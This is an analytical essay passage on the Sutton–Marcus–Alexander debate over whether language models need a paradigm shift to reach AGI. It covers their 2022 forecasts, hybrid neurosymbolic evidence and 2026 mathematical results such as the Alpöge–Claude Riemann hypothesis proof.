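In the 2025 interview, Sutton told Patel that language models were starting "in the wrong place". He argued that they learn what a person would say, not what will happen in the world. In his view, they have no goal outside the text, so nothing makes one answer right and another wrong, and they don't change when something unexpected happens. When Patel brought up the models' gold-medal results in mathematics, Sutton answered that mathematics is more like planning with known rules, whereas the consequences of acting in the physical world have to be learned from experience.

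He was less definite about whether language models are a case of the bitter lesson. They use vast amounts of computation, but they also depend on human knowledge and may run out of it. He expected systems that learn from experience to overtake them, which would be "another instance of the bitter lesson". By 2026 he was calling language models both a positive and a negative example of the lesson.

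In *Game over for pure LLMs*, Marcus reacted within minutes of reading a tweet that summarised the interview: "When Sutton sounds exactly like me, it's game over." In *The last few months have been devastating* (Marcus, 2025), he reports that Sutton thanked him for his critiques and agreed with them, and calls this "seismic".

Marcus and Sutton agree that language models lack proper world models and that predicting text is not enough. Sutton's agreement is significant because he wrote the scaling camp's favourite essay. Marcus also admits that they differ on solutions, since he would rely more on neurosymbolic methods and innate constraints, and Sutton more on reinforcement learning. But that description understates their disagreement. In the same interview, Sutton said that general methods such as search and learning had "just totally won" their old contest with symbolic methods. He objects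 to language models because they take in too much from people, whereas Marcus thinks their designers have built in too little.

Several people defended language models, mostly by arguing that imitation is a good place to start. Patel borrows an analogy from the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever, comparing human text to fossil fuels, which are finite but which industry needed before it could develop solar panels. He notes that AlphaGo was superhuman even though it first trained on human games. He adds that nobody knew how to train a model from scratch to solve Olympiad problems by reinforcement learning, but the method worked on models that had first learned from human text. This is a good answer to Sutton's claim that starting with human knowledge has always turned out badly in practice, but not to his prediction about which method will win in the end.

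Karpathy calls training on internet text "our crappy evolution", a practical substitute for what a zebra is born with. He accepts that human choices shape language models at every stage, and describes the models as ghosts of human writing, not animals. In Patel's interview, *Andrej Karpathy*, he said he was "very hesitant to take inspiration" from brains, because engineers are not running the process that produced brains. In *The Bitter Lesson's Bitter Lesson*, Trask uses Sutton's concern with computation against him, arguing that relearning everything evolution and culture have already worked out would take an enormous amount of it.

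*On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* is harsher. It accepts that a system that keeps learning from the real world might be a better approach, but calls it absurd to say that language models are not intelligent and have no goals. The criticism is fair where Sutton argues from definitions. His point about learning on the job is more concrete, and Patel concedes it. Patel also concedes that the models need far more training data than a person does and rely on a limited supply of human text. He still expects language models to reach AGI first, but thinks the systems they then build will follow Sutton's vision.

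Sutton's position in 2026 leaves more room for agreement. He told Sequoia Capital's interviewers that there is "nothing wrong with prior knowledge" and that it conflicts with learning only in practice. Khurram Javed, his former student and Oak Lab co-founder, said that developers could do as much training as they liked before releasing a model, and that the real disagreement was about letting it learn afterwards. Javed thinks developers can't simply add this ability to an existing language model and would have to train a new one from the beginning, using algorithms that also learn how to learn.

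## Scaling alone or a paradigm shift

If Javed is right that developers would have to start again with different algorithms, AI needs a paradigm shift, meaning a change in its basic method. Alexander and Marcus had already tried to estimate the probability that it needs one in June 2022, during their exchange about GPT-3's mistakes.

### The forecasts of June 2022

Alexander ended his second post with five predictions, and Marcus answered them in *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?* (2022). The percentages below are each man's estimate of the chance that a prediction would come true.

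| Prediction | Alexander | Marcus |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Before 2030, a language model based on deep learning is significantly better than those of 2022, by Marcus's own admission | 97% | broadly agreed |
| 2. Before 2030, such a model makes few or no embarrassing errors in practical reasoning, and perhaps beats a ten-year-old | 66% | found "deep-learning-based" too vague |
| 3. The first system that most people accept as AGI is a descendant, in some important way, of the deep learning behind GPT-3 | 90% | found "descendant" too soft |
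| 4. It is a descendant, and nobody has deliberately added neurosymbolic machinery of the kind Marcus favours | 66% | 20% |
| 5. It is a descendant, and it involves no further paradigm shift at all | 40% | 10% |

Marcus gave his own figures for the opposite outcomes, a 90% chance that AI needs a paradigm shift and an 80% chance that symbol manipulation will be part of the answer. He compared them with 60% and 34% for Alexander, which he got by subtracting Alexander's last two figures from 100. The subtraction may slightly overstate Alexander's figure for symbols, because his fourth prediction also fails if GPT-3's kind of learning contributes nothing important to AGI, and he gave that a 10% chance. His actual figure for symbols is therefore between 24% and 34%.

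Marcus also gave a less than 20% chance that scaling existing types of network alone would lead to AGI and reliable reasoning. He accepted the last two predictions as bets.

Marcus noted that he was in "complete agreement" with Yann LeCun, with whom he had often clashed, that something new was needed, though they disagreed about what it should be. Scientific American reports that LeCun has called neurosymbolic approaches "incompatible" with the way neural networks learn. His position therefore supports Marcus's 90% estimate, which concerns the need for something new, but weakens the 80% estimate, which concerns what it should be. Marcus also cited BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models that had just appeared with 442 authors. Its results showed that some abilities grew with model size while others hardly changed.

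The computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked Marcus to name something that even a GPT-10 would do badly if nobody added new ideas. In reply, Marcus promised to post a YouTube video admitting he was wrong if GPT-10 was just a bigger GPT-3 and could read whole novels, watch whole films and answer subtle questions about the characters and their motives.

### Where the line falls

Nobody can score the last three predictions until most people agree that AGI exists. Even then, both men might claim to have won, because they set different thresholds for AGI.

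Marcus would count a change as a paradigm shift if it went beyond scaling the networks of the time. His example was a language model that is only one component of a larger system, alongside a memory where the system can store and look up symbolic statements. Alexander was willing to add sensors, actuators and room for longer inputs without calling the result a shift. He also allowed the AGI's "brain" to differ from the AI of 2022 about as much as that differed from the AI of 2015. This is very permissive, because the transformer dates from 2017, so something equally important could be invented and Alexander could still win on his own wording.

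Whether reasoning models count as a paradigm shift depends on the definition. OpenAI released its first, o1, in 2024. A reasoning model writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. Developers train it by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, mostly in mathematics and programming, and reward the chains that end in a correct answer. By Alexander's 2022 wording, it is plainly a descendant of GPT-3 and not a shift, since the network is still a transformer. Marcus's post can support either answer. A reasoning model adds no new type of network, but it is also not "just bigger", because it learns from its own attempts as well as from text.

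Models that run code fit Marcus's definition better. The model writes a program, an ordinary interpreter executes it, and the model reads the result. The interpreter manipulates symbols in the strict sense, and engineers added it deliberately. Marcus had already praised a 2022 design called MRKL as explicitly neurosymbolic because its language model passes some questions to tools such as a calculator. Alexander could answer that an interpreter is one more actuator. Marcus has the stronger argument here, but giving a model a Python interpreter is a much smaller step than the programme he set out in 2020, which included stores of abstract knowledge and cognitive models.

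He had expected that if the first AGI were half language model and half something like Cyc, a huge hand-built store of common-sense facts, fans of language models would declare victory and he would claim a moral victory for symbols.

His promise about the video has a similar escape clause. The laboratories changed how they train models instead of building a GPT-3 many times the size, so he would not have to record it even if a model followed a novel perfectly. That is fair to Marcus, since he doubted pure scaling, but it also means that his most concrete test will probably never take place.

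### Data, electricity and stubborn tasks

Later in 2022, Marcus named three things that might bring scaling to a halt.

One was a shortage of data. William Merrill, Alex Warstadt and Tal Linzen had published a proof suggesting that language models might need an infeasible amount of text to learn what sentences mean, though Marcus warned that the proof made too many assumptions to be "taken as gospel". By 2025 the amount of computation that laboratories used to train models on existing text had stopped growing. Laboratories turned to reinforcement learning, in which the model's own attempts supply new training material, and progress continued by a different method from the one Marcus was criticising.

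He also worried about how much electricity scaling would need. A manuscript he was contributing to estimated that scaling up to master BIG-bench would take just over a quarter of the electricity the United States used in 2022. The estimate assumed the methods of the time, and laboratories later found more efficient ones. But the new methods also need a lot of computation. In OpenAI's charts for its early reasoning models, letting a model reason for 100 times as long raised its score on a mathematics competition from roughly 20% to 80%. Increasing reinforcement learning about 10,000-fold produced a similar gain.

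Scaling up the additional training took little computation at first because laboratories had started with so little of it. Once it uses as much computation as the original training on text, about the level xAI reported for its model Grok 4 in July 2025, another tenfold increase multiplies the total computation by 5.5. Computation is therefore a constraint, though it did not prevent the mathematical results of 2026.

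The last worry was that some important tasks might not improve with size. Marcus's example was a test of implied meaning by Laura Ruis and colleagues. If someone asks "Did you leave fingerprints?" and hears "I wore gloves", the answer is no. The best model scored 80.6%, and for most models size made little difference. Marcus thought a ceiling of about 80% on even one such task might mean "game over for scaling".

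But we cannot locate a ceiling from one year's models, and the image bet shows how quickly an apparent ceiling can move. Marcus also doesn't say how well people do on the test, so it is hard to know how bad 80.6% is. His broader point, that an average can rise while one necessary skill stays poor, is sound.

### The evidence for hybrids

In *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* (July 2025), Marcus wrote that neurosymbolic AI was "quietly winning". OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4 are reasoning models that can use tools such as a code interpreter. In his view, companies that had dismissed symbols for years were now relying on them.

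This is good evidence that symbolic tools help, but weaker evidence for building symbolic machinery into the model itself, because the network still determines when to write a program and what the program should do. A network that writes its own code is also close to what de Freitas predicted.

A robot study from Tufts University, by Timothy Duggan, Pierrick Lorang, Hong Lu and Matthias Scheutz, offers a more direct comparison. Marcus reports it in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* (2026). The task was the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack one piece at a time without ever putting a larger piece on a smaller one. The study compared two kinds of system. One combined neural networks, which recognised patterns, with a symbolic planner. The other kind, represented by two vision-language-action models, is related to language models and turns images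 and instructions into robot movements.

With three blocks, the hybrid succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 34% for the better of its two rivals. With four blocks, a version the hybrid had not encountered before, it succeeded 78% of the time, while neither rival completed the task. The hybrid also used almost 100 times less energy.

The gap is large, but the puzzle suits a planner about as well as any task could because it has a few exact rules and a textbook solution. Marcus concedes that the hybrid was "purpose-built" and that he would like a general system that can work out for itself what each situation needs. Sutton's objection to hand-built knowledge applies to this kind of design. Scientific American reports that he told Nature that adding a "more manually crafted element is probably a mistake". The study shows that a suitable planner generalises better than imitation on this puzzle,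 but it does not establish who or what will supply the planner for the next puzzle.

### If a new paradigm is needed, how long would it take?

Alexander returned to the subject in May 2026, in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*. This time he granted, for the sake of argument, that language models cannot become AGI, and asked why that should mean AGI is far off.

He estimates the wait with Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something that has lasted a certain time will probably last about as long again. The transformer was nine years old, so the typical wait for an equally important idea would be another nine years, though it could easily be shorter. In the simplest version of the rule, the chance that a method of age *t* is replaced within *s* years is *s*/(*t* + *s*). For the transformer, the chance within three years is 3/12, or 25%. For modern deep learning, which was 16 years old, the chance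 reaches 25% after a little more than five years. Alexander points out that this is about as soon as people who think language models alone will lead to AGI expect it to arrive.

He doesn't expect a long delay after the discovery either. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, but laboratories spent most of that time building up computing power, which they now have. He also thinks companies have little reason to risk trying new paradigms while more computation still improves results under the current one. If that stopped, they would try the proposals "already lying around", and scaling would continue from there.

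The weak step in Alexander's argument is assuming that an important new idea would be the right one. Even if there is a 25% chance of an idea as big as the transformer, the chance that it supplies what AGI needs is lower, and AGI might need several such ideas. Marcus would add that promising proposals need money before anyone can tell whether they work, and that most of the money has gone to language models. Still, Alexander's post is a good answer to anyone who assumes that "it needs a paradigm shift" means "not soon". Marcus's 90% figure has no date attached. He expressed his doubts about timing separately, and backed them by offering Elon Musk a $100,000 bet that AGI would not arrive by 2029.

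### The Riemann hypothesis

The hardest case for Marcus came from mathematics. The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns where a particular function equals zero. It implies that the number of primes up to *n* stays very close to a simple estimate, with an error not much larger than the square root of *n*. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. According to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, superforecasters had given a 10% chance that another Millennium Prize problem would be solved by the end of the year.

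The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing proofs in enough detail that a program can check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it a day later in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They confirmed that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis and ran several independently written checkers. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports a separate check of all 175,187 files, which found no errors and no assumptions beyond Lean's three standard axioms.

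Alpöge's announcement describes how he and Claude divided the work. They started from an argument by Stepanov that settles a related problem in a different setting. It relies on multiplicity, which roughly means making something vanish many times at the same point and has no obvious equivalent for whole numbers. Alpöge saw how to combine two ideas in a simplified case and steered the work towards a setting where the same tricks might apply in general. This led to chains of "theta lifts", operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another, with each link imitating some multiplicity. For a sum of length *X*, Claude suggested a chain of √*X* links, an idea that Alpöge expected to make mathematicians "fall out of their chairs". He writes that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", and that he has little mastery of some of the mathematics the proof uses.

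Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, called the proof "truly, genuinely amazing" but denied that it was a sign of AGI. He argued that current AI could not have done it alone, because Alpöge had guided the whole process. He gave much of the credit to Lean and to Mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of mathematics that people had built over years. He compared the proof to Deep Blue's victory, an astonishing use of brute force that did not generalise to much else.

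Alpöge's account supports Marcus on guidance, at least for the early stages. It fits less well with Marcus's remark that, as far as he had heard, the proof introduced no new techniques. Alpöge describes several new ideas, though mathematicians have yet to work out how useful they are elsewhere. Marcus also cited the proof's reported length of 250,000 pages as a sign of inelegance. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge later admitted this figure was a joke and the true length was about 60,000 pages.

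Lean checked the proof but did not come up with its chains of theta lifts, and Alpöge presents the formal version as something he and Claude did in addition to finding the argument. But without Lean, hardly anyone would have trusted an enormous proof that its human co-author had not fully mastered. Aaronson (2026) notes in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that no AI result with a Lean certificate had needed a retraction, while several without one had. Marcus has always said that language models are unreliable by themselves, and in this case the result was reliable because Lean, a symbolic program, had checked it.

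The comparison with Deep Blue is less convincing. Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas Claude is a general language model that people also use to write software and answer letters. If Claude's skill in mathematics does not carry over to other fields, that will not be because its makers built it only for mathematics.

### Results without a guide

Other results from 2026 make it hard to treat human guidance as essential. In May an OpenAI reasoning model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős. In *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic's latest headlines*, Marcus quotes the computer scientist Cal Newport, who thought it most significant that the model had managed without the intricate supporting software that most such tools use. This is evidence against the idea that such mathematics needs an elaborate hybrid system. Newport cites the mathematician Thomas Bloom, who noted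 that most people working on the conjecture had thought it true, while the model kept looking for evidence that it was false. The result therefore went against expert opinion, whereas most experts already believed the Riemann hypothesis. Marcus objected that "we have a numerator but not a denominator", because nobody knew how many prompts OpenAI had tried or how many had failed.

In October OpenAI published a new set of 722 papers, in 372 groups of related results, and said it had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). That is very roughly one group of results for every eleven problems. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most came from a single prompt to a single agent. They took about three hours of computation on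 average, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. People still chose the problems, but nobody steered the model through them as Alpöge had steered Claude.

Marcus's better argument is that a machine can verify an answer in mathematics, but nobody has anything like Lean for medicine, biology, business or robotics. He predicted in 2024 that methods relying on verification would help more in mathematics than elsewhere. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who starts from the same premise and finds it alarming. He expects the methods to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including improving AI.
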